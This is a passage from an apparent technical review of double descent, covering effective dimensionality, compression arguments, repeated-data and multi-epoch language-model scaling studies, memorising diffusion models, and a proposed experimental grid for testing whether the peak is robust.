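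To check that the flat directions have little effect, Maddox and colleagues trained a network with 2,181 parameters to separate two classes of points in a plane. They moved the parameters by half the length of the parameter vector along the 500 flattest directions, and the network still classified every point the same way. A move a hundred times smaller along the three steepest directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

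They then measured effective dimensionality in ResNet18s of increasing width trained on CIFAR-100. It rose until the networks could fit the training data and then fell, as test loss did after its peak. An advantage over the effective number of parameters on test inputs is that they calculated it from the training data alone. But they estimated only the 100 largest eigenvalues, and since each adds less than one, the result could never exceed 100. They argue that the missing eigenvalues contribute very little. A check on small networks, where they could calculate every eigenvalue, supports the method. Adding layers to these networks produced double descent in both test loss and effective dimensionality, while adding width produced a peak in neither.

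They also compared how well several measures correlate with test loss, using only networks with a training loss below 0.1. Path-norm measures the size of the weights along all routes through a network. Sharpness reflects how small a random change to the weights can be and still noticeably raise training error.

| Measure | ResNet18s, original labels | ResNet18s, 20% wrong labels | CNNs, varying width and depth |
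|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensionality | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Path-norm | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Logarithm of path-norm | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sharpness | −0.84 | 0.66 | −0.86 |

The correlations for ResNets are weaker evidence than they appear. The cutoff removes most of the networks before the peak, and in the remaining ones test loss mostly falls as width increases. Any quantity that also falls with width will therefore correlate strongly with test loss. The CNNs are a better test because their depth varied too, so networks with the same number of parameters could differ in shape. Among the CNNs that fitted the data, the deep ones had lower effective dimensionality and lower test loss than the wide, shallow ones.

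The logarithm of path-norm did about as well as effective dimensionality, or better, in all three columns. Maddox and colleagues prefer effective dimensionality because it is easier to interpret, and they tried the logarithm only after the plain path-norm had done badly. That preference is reasonable, but the correlations alone don't show that effective dimensionality is the quantity that matters.

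### Does effective dimensionality fall in linear regression?

Maddox and colleagues also report that effective dimensionality follows double descent in a linear model. They used 200 training examples and 20 informative features, each equal to the label plus random noise, then kept adding features of pure noise. Curth and colleagues say that effective dimensionality cannot explain double descent in linear regression, because it does not fall once there are more features than examples.

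Curth and colleagues base this on a limiting case. Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so they let z shrink to zero. Each non-zero eigenvalue then adds exactly one to the effective dimensionality, which equals the smaller of n and p. As p grows, the effective dimensionality therefore rises to n at the threshold and stays there.

Using a positive z does not fix the measure. In linear regression with squared loss, the Hessian is XᵀX, where X is the matrix of training inputs. Its non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of the n × n matrix XXᵀ. Each new feature adds a matrix to XXᵀ that never lowers its eigenvalues, and every term λ/(λ + z) increases with λ. So for any fixed z, adding features cannot lower the effective dimensionality. This holds for any features, including those that Maddox and colleagues used.

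An identity in their paper suggests how both results could be right. For a matrix A with r non-zero eigenvalues, the effective dimensionality of A with constant z, plus that of its inverse with constant 1/z, equals r. (The inverse leaves any zero eigenvalues at zero.) Past the threshold, r stays at n, so when one rises the other must fall. The table applies this to the earlier example with 100 training examples and independent features, using large-sample formulas.

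| Features p | Hessian, z near 0 | Hessian, z = 10 | Inverse of Hessian, constant 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 42.6 | 7.4 |
| 90 | 90 | 68.4 | 21.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| 110 | 100 | 76.8 | 23.2 |
| 200 | 100 | 91.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 98.9 | 1.1 |

The measure in the last column peaks at p = n. It counts directions that the training inputs cover only weakly. An exact fit divides noise by small singular values in these directions, so this version of the measure tracks the known cause of the double descent peak.

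Rescaling is another possible explanation, though a less natural one. Dividing the Hessian by p keeps the total variance of the features fixed, but with z = 0.1 the effective dimensionality still rises, from about 73 at 100 features to 85 at 200 and 90 at 1,000. Dividing by p² instead, with z = 0.001, gives about 73, 76 and 49, so the measure eventually falls, but it is still rising just past the threshold.

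Maddox and colleagues describe the plotted quantity as the effective dimensionality of the Hessian, but they don't give the constant or the scaling for this example. If they used the unscaled Hessian with a fixed constant, the curve could not have fallen. So Curth and colleagues are right under the usual definition, and for a broader reason than the one they give.

A more basic problem is that effective dimensionality is computed from the Hessian, which in linear regression does not depend on the coefficients. Past the threshold, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly. They all have the same effective dimensionality, but their test errors can differ without limit. The measure therefore cannot explain why the minimum-norm solution predicts better than another exact fit. The effective number of parameters on test inputs can distinguish between fitting methods, because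 it uses the weights that each method gives to the training labels.

In a neural network, the Hessian depends on where training ends, so effective dimensionality can fall as width increases. But with cross-entropy, part of the fall may come from the network becoming more confident on its training images. In a two-class problem, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output is q(1 − q), where q is the probability given to the correct class. At q = 0.95 the curvature is 0.0475 and the loss is 0.05. At q = 0.999 both are about 0.001. Both losses are below the cutoff of 0.1, but the curvature differs by a factor of almost 50. A wider, more confident network could therefore have a lower effective dimensionality without making smoother predictions on new images. Comparing networks at closely matched training losses would show how much of the fall comes from confidence.

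### Wilson's case that nothing needs rethinking

Wilson, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, uses effective dimensionality in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) as part of a broader argument that double descent is neither unique to neural networks nor hard to explain. It is clearly not unique to neural networks, since linear models show it too and physicists described it around 1990.

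Below the interpolation threshold, a larger model fits the training data better, and more of its parameters depend on the details of the data. Once many parameter settings fit perfectly, they can't be distinguished by training loss. As the model grows further, flat solutions take up a larger share of the parameter space, so training is more likely to reach one. Flat solutions need less precise parameters, which makes them easier to compress, and compressible models that fit their training data tend to predict well.

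The underlying principle, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, is that a model can allow complicated solutions but favour simpler ones. One example is a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. On three test problems of differing complexity, it did as well as or better than both a degree-2 polynomial and an unpenalised degree-15 one at every sample size. The number of parameters therefore did not determine overfitting.

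The link from compression to prediction has a proof behind it. Suppose a trained classifier can be stored in C bits, under a coding scheme chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples:

test error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 8,000 bits has a test error at most 23.6 percentage points above its training error. If it compresses to 4,000 bits, the gap is at most 16.7 points. The formula does not include the raw parameter count. Wilson cites work in which a bound of this kind guaranteed an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. Wilson also cites results in which larger networks past the threshold were more compressible.

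This shows that good predictions from very large networks are compatible with old theory, but it explains less about the peak. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, and the error can be low even when the limit is high. A network near the threshold might therefore compress badly and still predict well.

The explanation of why larger models find flatter solutions is also incomplete. Wilson calls the reason larger models prefer compressible solutions "a fascinating open question", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that double descent is not mysterious. Some of the evidence for the volume explanation comes from experiments in which researchers drew random parameters until they found a set with low training loss. The resulting networks predicted new data competitively, which suggests the optimiser contributes little. But in the 5,000-unit digit network, test loss varied tenfold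 with the learning rate, even though every solution fitted the training data.

Flatness depends on how researchers measure it. In two columns of the correlation table, the networks that looked sharper had lower test loss. Maddox and colleagues attribute this to size, because randomly changing every weight adds up to a larger change when there are more weights. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it also changes the Hessian, and so can change the measured flatness, but leaves every prediction the same. Wilson accepts that flatness is not the only influence on test error and that this kind of rescaling makes counterexamples easy to construct.

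For linear models, Wilson says that effective dimensionality falls past the threshold because the signal spreads over more parameters. But the table of linear models shows that it does not fall under the usual definition. Wilson's other reason, that least squares selects the solution with the smallest norm, does not have this problem.

### Size before training, complexity after it

Plotting test error against a measure of complexity other than size helps reconcile double descent with classical theory. If the widest networks make the smoothest predictions on new inputs, their low test error fits the classical warning that overly complex models generalise poorly. The peak remains, but it moves to the right-hand end of the plot, where complexity is highest.

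For deep networks, even the single U-shaped curve has not yet been shown. The main plots in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* show error and effective parameters separately against width. Effective dimensionality cannot give a single curve on its own, because it is low both for networks too small to fit the data and for very wide ones that predict well. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks with similar training losses.

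An engineer choosing a model, however, has to set the width before training, and the width determines how much compute and storage the network needs. In the cats-and-dogs experiment, a network with 5,000 hidden units has about 330,000 parameters to train and store, however few of them are effective. If large trained networks compress as well as Wilson says, the engineer can save some storage later, but can't recover the compute used in training. The plot against width is therefore the relevant one for this decision, and a peak in it is a reason to be wary of certain sizes under that training protocol.

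The alternative measures can be computed only after training. EMC has the same drawback, since finding the largest dataset that a procedure can fit means running the procedure. The alternative measures can still help someone choose between trained models. The effective number on test inputs requires no test labels, and effective dimensionality requires no test data. But where labelled examples are available, measuring the error directly is simpler and more reliable. With a thousand examples, an estimated error rate of 20 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

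None of these measures predicted, before training, that a particular family of deep networks would have a peak. The effective number of parameters could not predict this by itself, because it does not depend on the amount of noise. In the worked linear example with clean labels, the excess risk is zero at every size below the threshold and then rises steadily, so there is no peak at p = n. The effective number of parameters on new inputs still peaks there, exactly as it does with noisy labels. Similarly, in the ResNets on CIFAR-100, effective dimensionality was highest near the threshold even though classification error had no peak.

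Predictions of the peak's location have been more accurate in random-feature models with squared error, where the peak occurs at p = n, than in neural networks. The nearest equivalent for networks is the parameter count that Belkin and colleagues used for their digit networks, but it is far from the location of the small peak that Kuzborskij and colleagues found.

Researchers may be able to make a forecast from the effective number before training if the network is very wide and in the lazy regime. The gradients of such a network hardly change during training, so researchers could calculate the weights on the labels from the starting parameters and combine them with an estimate of the noise. This would work least well for networks that learn their own features, which are the ones people most want to predict.

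## Does double descent appear in large models as they are trained now?

Most people who train large models have never had to plan around a double descent peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* therefore calls double descent an "edge case", meaning a surprising laboratory result with little bearing on real applications. The paper also counts grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis as edge cases.

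The paper argues that early stopping and stochastic gradient descent normally prevent the peak. It also notes that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies, in which researchers train models of many sizes and plot loss against size, data or computing power. It cites Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) for language models, and Zhai and colleagues (2022) for image models (vision transformers). It suggests that regularisation may explain why the curves in these studies have no peak.

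The paper still argues that research on double descent is valuable. It objects to explaining double descent in isolation, which it compares to solving a puzzle. It is more favourable to work that uses the peak to test general theories, such as Heckel and Yilmaz's work on layer-by-layer step sizes and research on the effective number of parameters in neural networks. It also credits double descent with making researchers reconsider memorisation and the bias-variance trade-off.

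### One pass over the data

For language models, single-pass training is a simpler explanation than regularisation. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports that most earlier large language models were trained on each piece of text only once. In a single pass, the model predicts each token before learning from it, so the training loss is effectively a test loss. Galactica, an exception, made 4.25 passes, and its validation loss kept falling.

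One published example shows how far this leaves a language model from the interpolation threshold. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained Transformers on 100 billion tokens each and reported approximate losses for a model with 800 million parameters. The last three rows below follow from their figures.

| Quantity | Value |
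|---|---|
| Parameters | 800 million |
| Training tokens | 100 billion |
| Typical loss per token | 2.0 nats |
| Loss per token if fully memorised | 0 nats |
| Tokens per parameter | 125 |
| Information the model fails to predict | about 290 billion bits |
| Storage in the weights, at 32 bits each | about 26 billion bits |

A loss of 2.0 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14 per cent. To reach the threshold, it would have to memorise everything it cannot predict. That is about eleven times more information than its weights can hold, so no optimiser or length of training could get it there.

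Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla ratio after their model. At the same loss, that leaves about 58 bits to memorise for each parameter, still more than 32. Under this rule the data grow in proportion to the model, so making the model larger doesn't lower the ratio. Kim and colleagues, in their work on language models with limited data, note that some developers use around 2,000 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run.

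Kim and colleagues point out that Kaplan and colleagues had already found that loss eventually rises with model size when the amount of data is fixed.

The one-pass explanation may not apply to vision transformers, because most machine learning makes repeated passes over the training data, and an image model trained that way could come close to the threshold. *Not All Explanations* cites the vision study without giving its training errors, so readers cannot tell from the citation alone whether the models avoided the threshold or crossed it without a peak.

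### Repeating a small part of the data

A model that sees most of its text once may still see some of it many times, because web collections contain duplicates and developers deliberately repeat good sources. Hernandez and colleagues studied this by training each model on 100 billion tokens, with 90 per cent drawn from text used once and 10 per cent from a small set of repeated text. They varied the size of the repeated set, so a smaller set was repeated more times.

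Loss on new text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. For the model with 800 million parameters, this happened when a set equal to 0.1 per cent of the training tokens was repeated about 100 times. The model then performed almost as badly as one with 340 million parameters, although 90 per cent of its training text was not repeated.

The damage was greatest where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero. This links the damage to an interpolation threshold for the repeated text only, since the model was still far from memorising the rest. Hernandez and colleagues suggest checking the loss on repeated text as a warning sign.

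They also explain why training would lead to such a poor result. Halving the size of the 800-million-parameter model raises its loss from about 2.0 to 2.2 nats. If the full-size model memorises the repeated text and predicts everything else only as well as the half-size model, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0. Memorising therefore lowers the training loss, even though it makes predictions on new text much worse. A very small repeated set uses little of the model's capacity, and a very large one is too hard to memorise, so repeated sets of intermediate size do the most damage.

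With 90 per cent of the tokens repeated, the 800-million-parameter model showed epoch-wise double descent. With 50 per cent repeated, test loss reached a long plateau instead of rising. The researchers had added no wrong labels, so this is another exception to the general rule that epoch-wise double descent needs label noise, although the evidence is for test loss rather than error rate.

The effect across model sizes was milder. With 10 per cent of tokens repeated and about 1,220 repeats, models with 10 million to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. By these figures, the equivalent size rises from 5.5 million to 55 million and then to 800 million parameters, so larger models still did better. Repetition raised the loss, but the loss still fell as model size increased, without a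 peak.

A smooth scaling curve for average loss can also hide damage to specific abilities. When 3 per cent of the tokens came from repeats, overall loss was at worst equal to that of a model 1.15 times smaller. But on a test of copying a paragraph that appeared several times in a row, some models performed like models three times smaller.

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the small models had far more text per parameter than the large ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but scaled the amount of text to model size. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on 5 to 80 tokens per parameter, again with 10 per cent of the tokens repeated.

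Loss was again highest at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1.0 to 4.2 per cent above the loss without repetition. Because loss falls slowly as computing power increases, even a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in computing power. At 20 tokens per parameter, the worst repeat count made the largest model no better than a model trained without repetition on 67 per cent of the computing power. That estimate relies on a scaling curve fitted to only six models, and Chudnovsky and colleagues are more certain of the shape of the loss curve than of the exact size of the effect.

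The peak does not occur at a fixed ratio of parameters to repeated tokens. The smallest model did worst with about 50,000 repeated tokens, or about 680 parameters per repeated token. The largest did worst with about 4.5 million, or about 76 parameters per repeated token.

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in a misspecified linear regression with correct labels, where the unseen part of the signal acts like noise. This noise partly cancels out across ten different examples, but it is identical in ten copies of one example, so the variance of its sum is 100 times that of a single example, compared with ten times for different examples. The damage is smaller when the repeated set is small enough for the model to fit it using only a few of its coefficients. Repeated text can therefore cause a peak without any feature specific to Transformers.

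### Many passes over limited text

A model that sees all of its training text many times can approach the threshold for the whole dataset. In the most direct test so far, a small one, Fraij and Dauncey (2025, *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*) trained 12-layer Transformers of many widths on about 302,000 tokens of Shakespeare for up to 50 epochs, with a weight decay of 0.1.

For ordinary next-token models, test loss began to rise with width only after about 21 epochs. It peaked at a width of around 400 (roughly 40 million parameters, or more than a hundred per training token) and stayed high in wider models, falling only a little. When Fraij and Dauncey used each model's loss at its best epoch, the rise disappeared and loss levelled off as width increased.

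They conclude that the second descent seen in image classification may not occur in language modelling. That is possible, but they identify the interpolation threshold from the peak in test loss, not from training loss. Without the training losses, we can't tell how closely the widest models fitted the text, or whether longer training would have produced a second descent. The dataset is also tiny for language modelling.

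Larger studies of repeated training also find the rise. In Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, models had 15 million to a billion parameters and made up to 16 passes over 50 million to 6 billion tokens. The simplest formula they fitted to the losses is:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R)]^β + P × R × N/U

N is the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens and R the number of extra passes. The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula, in which loss falls towards a floor E as models and data grow. The last is a penalty for overfitting. If U and R stay fixed, the second term shrinks as the model grows while the penalty keeps increasing, so the predicted loss falls once and then rises without limit.

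This is the classical U-shaped curve, and Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge that their formula cannot represent double descent. But when they repeated the study on a second collection of web text, formulas of this kind still explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in loss among models trained for several epochs. So any second descent among these models was probably small, although a formula could fit well overall and still miss one among the very largest.

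Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the penalty coefficient P by about 70 per cent. It also raised the loss after a single pass, so engineers have a reason to keep the lower value when they have plenty of text. Two other studies support this distinction between single-pass and repeated training. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), removing weight decay severely harmed billion-parameter next-token models that made 96 passes over a billion tokens, but mattered little when they saw 96 billion tokens once. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that the usual weight decay of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting over many epochs, and that results improved steadily up to 0.5, the highest value tested.

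Whether loss falls steadily with model size depends on tuning. Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens, and loss fell steadily with size only when they tuned weight decay for each size. Their largest model had seven parameters for every unique token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with half as much text. They trained models of five sizes on 100 million tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs separately for each size. They also trained diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Diffusion losses are upper bounds, so they are best compared with one another.

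| Training, with validation loss in nats | 72M | 140M | 257M | 664M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, one epoch | 4.87 | 4.96 | 5.03 | 5.02 | 5.30 |
| Next token, many epochs, weight decay 0.1 | – | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 | – |
| Next token, many epochs, all three settings tuned | 3.62 | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | – | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 | – |
| Diffusion, stronger weight decay | – | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 | – |

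With full tuning, loss fell with every increase in model size. The best weight decay rose from 0.4 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the largest. Xu and colleagues then trained models on computer code without retuning the settings, and loss again fell with every increase in size, from 1.06 to 0.98. They also tuned models on 200, 300 and 400 million tokens. Having less text raised the loss of large models more than that of small ones, so there was no sign of sample-wise double descent.

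Early stopping may not be enough to prevent loss from rising with model size. Xu and colleagues report each diffusion model's loss at its best epoch, yet with a weight decay of 0.1, the model with 664 million parameters had a higher loss than the one with 257 million. Stronger weight decay removed the rise.

The one-epoch row shows that a rise in loss need not be part of a double descent. These models trained for only about 380 steps, one pass over 100 million tokens, and their loss was near 5 nats, so they were far from fitting their text. The rise must have another cause, perhaps a learning rate poorly suited to such a short run.

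None of these larger studies found a peak followed by a second descent as model size increased. The tuned models provide little evidence about behaviour at the threshold, because strong weight decay discourages fitting the training data closely. The weakly regularised models are more informative, because they often got worse as they grew and did not recover at sizes up to about a billion parameters.

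### Diffusion models that memorise

Image-generating diffusion models show a complete peak, but larger models do not end up generalising better. Urfin and colleagues trained networks on face photographs, varying network size, the number of photographs and the number of noise patterns per photograph. Each network trained for two million steps without regularisation. The peak came roughly where the number of parameters equalled the number of values to fit. Each photograph has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so with 2,048 photographs and eight noise patterns each, there are 2,048 × 8 × 1,024, or about 17 million, values to fit. The researchers do not expect this count to locate the peak for every architecture.

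Test loss stayed high past the peak because a diffusion model that fits its training set exactly will reproduce those photographs instead of generating new faces. The best way to remove noise, judged only on the training photographs, is to pull each noisy picture towards the photographs it could have come from.

Urfin and colleagues tested this by adding fresh noise to the training photographs. The largest networks had very low loss on these photographs but high loss on new faces, so they handled the new noise well but had partly memorised the photographs. Variance fell past the peak, as in the usual account of double descent, but bias grew because training was leading the networks towards the wrong target. The researchers call this "malign overfitting".

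When the researchers used early stopping, taking each network at its lowest test loss, the peak disappeared and loss fell steadily with size. The best models were then the large ones, so the memorisation came from size combined with very long, unregularised training. However, the early-stopped networks still showed double descent in the Fréchet inception distance, a standard score for the quality of generated images. The researchers suspect, but have not shown, that choosing the stopping point by that score would remove it.

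Ordinary diffusion training probably never reaches the peak. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour images with 3,072 values each. With about 2,000 noise patterns per image, the rough count used for the faces would put the peak near 300 billion parameters. Someone who trained a typical diffusion model for too long would see only ordinary overfitting.

### How much the missing peak counts

A smooth curve from one-pass training is very weak evidence against a peak at the interpolation threshold, because the models are too far from fitting their data. But it is good evidence that developers who train this way will not encounter the peak.

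*Not All Explanations* is therefore right about much of current practice, but regularisation is probably not the main reason. The models have few parameters relative to the amount of text, which is enough to explain the one-pass curves. Stochastic gradient descent cannot explain the smooth results of Kim and colleagues or Xu and colleagues, because both used AdamW.

Published scaling laws can also look smoother than the experiments behind them. In the Chinchilla formula, loss can only fall as a model grows, so the fitted curve could not show a peak even if the data contained one. Kim and colleagues note that *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* fitted a formula in which more epochs never raise the loss, after removing most of the runs that overfitted. That may be a sensible way to predict well-behaved training, but the fitted curve is not evidence that overfitting or double descent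 is absent.

The repeated-data experiments bear more directly on robustness, and their results are mixed. They support the claim that loss peaks when a model can only just memorise a repeated set, with natural text and no added label noise. But in the weakly regularised language models, loss often rose without falling again, and the diffusion models recovered only partly. This counts against the idea that making a generative model large enough will undo the harm of overfitting. It is weaker evidence about classifiers, which can fit their training data exactly without reproducing them.

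Double descent may also become harder to avoid in practice as text runs short. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent a year while the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Chudnovsky and colleagues write that the best public text is already exhausted and that developers now have to repeat it. If so, language models will lose some of the distance from the threshold that kept earlier ones clear of the peak, and avoiding it will depend more on weight decay, early stopping and control of duplicates.

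## What would a robust test require?

Many of the conflicting results on double descent come from experiments that differ in several ways at once, as the 2019 Adam and SGD runs did. A robust test would test every combination of optimiser, schedule and label noise level in one experiment, and define what counts as a peak before training begins.

### A similar dispute about language models

Researchers have already resolved one disagreement of this kind. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated that the best size for a language model grows as the computing budget to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated a power of 0.50. With ten times the computing budget, the best model would be 5.4 times larger by Kaplan's estimate and 3.2 times larger by Hoffmann's.

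*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) closely reproduced the Kaplan result and then corrected one setting after another, using over 900 training runs. Counting the computation in the model's last layer lowered the exponent from 0.84 to 0.71, and shortening the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the later decay of the learning rate to each run's length made little difference (0.57). Tuning the optimiser separately for each model size, with no learning-rate decay, brought the exponent to 0.50.

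Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give more weight to how parameters are counted. In five tiny models, leaving out the embedding parameters (which turn tokens into vectors) raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.74, while four optimisation schemes gave values between 0.46 and 0.58. Embeddings are a large share of a tiny model, which probably explains part of the difference between the two accounts. The order of corrections may also matter, since the apparent effect of one setting can depend on which others have already been corrected. A crossed grid avoids this problem by testing every combination of settings.

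The dispute returned in July 2026, when Diogo Almeida, who had worked on language-model optimisation at OpenAI, wrote in a blog post that the original result had a "bug". He asked only for a corrective note on the original paper, but Chinese social media users turned this into a story about a trillion dollars of wasted computing. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) checked the story against the 2024 papers and found that Porian and colleagues had tested and rejected its most popular explanation, the decay of the learning rate. The supposed bug was a set of reasonable-looking choices about counting and training, similar to those disputed in double descent.

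### Deciding what counts as a peak

Networks of the same size give different test errors when they start from different random weights, so some widths will look worse than others by chance. Suppose the true curve is flat across 12 widths and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. With one run per width, the highest and lowest errors would differ by about 1.6 points on average. Averaging five runs per width would reduce that gap to about 0.7 points.

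Nakkiran and colleagues report five trials for only three of their figures, and the comparison of Adam with SGD is not one of them. But they have published their raw data, so anyone can apply a stricter definition of double descent to their curves without training new models.

A workable definition has two parts:

- The threshold width is the smallest width at which average training error, measured against the labels used in training, is below 1 per cent.
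- A peak exists if average test error at the threshold width, or at the next width on either side, is higher than the lowest average among smaller widths and the lowest among larger ones. Both gaps should be at least one percentage point and at least three standard errors.

With the standard deviation above, three standard errors are 0.95 points, so the two limits are nearly the same. Tying the peak to the threshold also means that a rise elsewhere, such as the "final ascent" in very wide networks, does not count as double descent. The 1 per cent tolerance is stricter than the 10 per cent used in 2019.

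The same rule should apply separately to loss and classification error, because the ResNets that Maddox and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 had a peak in loss but not in error.

### Widths on both sides of the threshold

A sweep of model sizes has to begin with networks too small to fit their data. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 10,000 units on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They used AdamW, with each training set as a single batch and no explicit regularisation. Test error only fell as the networks grew. They report that ten or fewer units were enough to fit every training set perfectly, so they saw the second descent without the first descent or the peak.

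A threshold of ten hidden units, or 7,960 parameters, is surprisingly low. By the count that Belkin and colleagues used, 60,000 images in ten classes should need about 600,000 parameters, or 755 units. A parameter count is therefore a poor guide to where a sweep should begin, and a short pilot that measures only training error would be safer.

The stopping rule might have hidden a peak as well. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos trained each network until it converged or reached zero training error. In Liu and Flanigan's random-feature models, the peak took several times longer to appear than zero training error did. A sweep could therefore cross the threshold and still miss the peak if training stops as soon as each network reaches zero training error.

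The widest networks should be far past the threshold. In Liu and Lu's arithmetic experiments, the width at which test accuracy stopped improving depended on the activation function. Xue and colleagues found that loss could start rising again in very wide networks. A sweep that ends just after the peak would show neither where accuracy stops improving nor whether loss rises again.

### Equal steps and equal training loss

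Giving every network the same number of steps is the fairest way to compare widths, but faster optimisers will fit the training data more closely in those steps. If Adam produces a peak in test error and SGD does not, SGD may only have fitted the data less closely. Comparing the two at the same width and the same training loss, say 0.01 nats, would test this. If their test errors match, the optimiser mainly affects how quickly training reaches that loss. If SGD still has the lower test error, it has found a better solution.

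This comparison works between optimisers at one width, but not across the whole range of widths. Networks well below the threshold never reach such a low loss, so a curve drawn at that loss would have no points for them.

The comparison needs no extra training if researchers record losses and errors often enough. *Two Speeds of Learning* saved each network at 200 logarithmically spaced points over 4,000 epochs, which would be enough here. But test error often drops when the learning rate decays, so a network halfway through a decaying schedule is not comparable with one that has finished. The constant-rate runs therefore give the cleanest comparison at equal loss.

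### Clean labels and wrong ones

A claim about clean labels needs labels that people have checked. If Northcutt and colleagues' algorithm flagged the same share of CIFAR-10's training images as it did of the test images, it would flag about 1,375 of the 50,000. Having five people review each flagged image would take about 6,900 judgements, which is a small job. CIFAR-100 would take about 56,000 judgements.

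Reviewers should correct wrong labels and keep the images. Many flagged images are hard or ambiguous, so removing them would both reduce label noise and make the task easier. If the peak then disappeared, it would be unclear whether the wrong labels or the hard images had caused the peak. Some unflagged errors will remain, so "audited" describes the labels more accurately than "clean".

### Separate axes for width, depth and ensembles

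Curth and colleagues showed that plotting two ways of adding parameters on one axis can create a second descent in forests, so a robust test needs to plot width, depth and ensemble size on separate axes. Depth could matter in networks too, since Maddox and colleagues found that adding layers to their small networks produced double descent, while adding width did not.

Cheng and Spiegel cite evidence from Wilson and Izmailov that averaging several networks can remove the peak. Studying the effect of ensemble size requires no extra training runs, because five runs at each width can also be combined into ensembles of two to five networks. All five networks should be trained on the same wrong labels, unlike the ResNets in the 2019 voting experiment.

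*Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) does much of this for language models trained repeatedly on limited text. Its formula for loss has a separate term for ensembling, which is zero for a single model. However, its plot of recommended model size uses the total parameter count of all models in the ensemble. That total is useful for planning a budget, but a curve of loss against it could not show whether an improvement came from larger models or from more of them.

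### A concrete grid

The five-layer CNN on CIFAR-10 is a good first choice, because it is cheap and is the network on which Adam and SGD disagreed with clean labels. The main grid would cross:

- **12 widths:** k = 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 20, 32 and 64
- **4 optimisers:** SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon
- **3 schedules:** a constant learning rate, inverse-square-root decay, and cosine decay (a smooth fall to near zero)
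- **3 levels of label noise:** 0, 10 and 20 per cent, added to audited labels
- **5 random seeds**

That makes 12 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 2,160 runs. The widths are closest together around 9, where an earlier study found that CNNs of this kind first fit clean labels. The pilot may shift these widths. The networks range from about 1,800 to 1.56 million parameters, and the largest has about 50 times as many as a network of width 9.

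Every run would last 1.56 million steps with 128 images per step, as the 2019 Adam runs did. Each combination of optimiser and schedule would use the same starting learning rate at every width, because lowering the rate for the widest networks produced a false rise in test loss in the digit networks of Kim, Sun and Liang. The main runs would use no augmentation, weight decay or early stopping. A separate part of the study would tune its settings using 5,000 images set aside from the training data.

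Leaving out seeds and widths, the grid has 36 combinations of optimiser, schedule and label noise. Nakkiran and colleagues have filled four of them for this network:

| Optimiser | Constant rate | Inverse square root | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | – | 0%: no peak; 10% and 20%: peak | – |
| SGD with momentum | – | – | – |
| Adam | 0%: peak | – | – |
| Muon | – | – | – |

Even these four need repeating, because the SGD runs lasted only 500,000 steps and Gu and colleagues reported a clean-label peak in similar CNNs. For ResNet18s trained with Adam at a constant learning rate, the 2019 experiments cover all three noise levels across widths, and *Two Speeds of Learning* covers them over training time. Liu and Lu tested Muon across widths, but only on arithmetic with wrong labels. The biggest gap is in clean-label runs across widths, which critics and defenders disagree about most.

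### Four additions to the grid

If SGD shows no peak on clean labels, the test should train models at the three widths nearest the threshold for ten times as long. Liu and Flanigan recovered missing peaks this way in random-feature models. With three schedules and five seeds, this takes 45 long runs.

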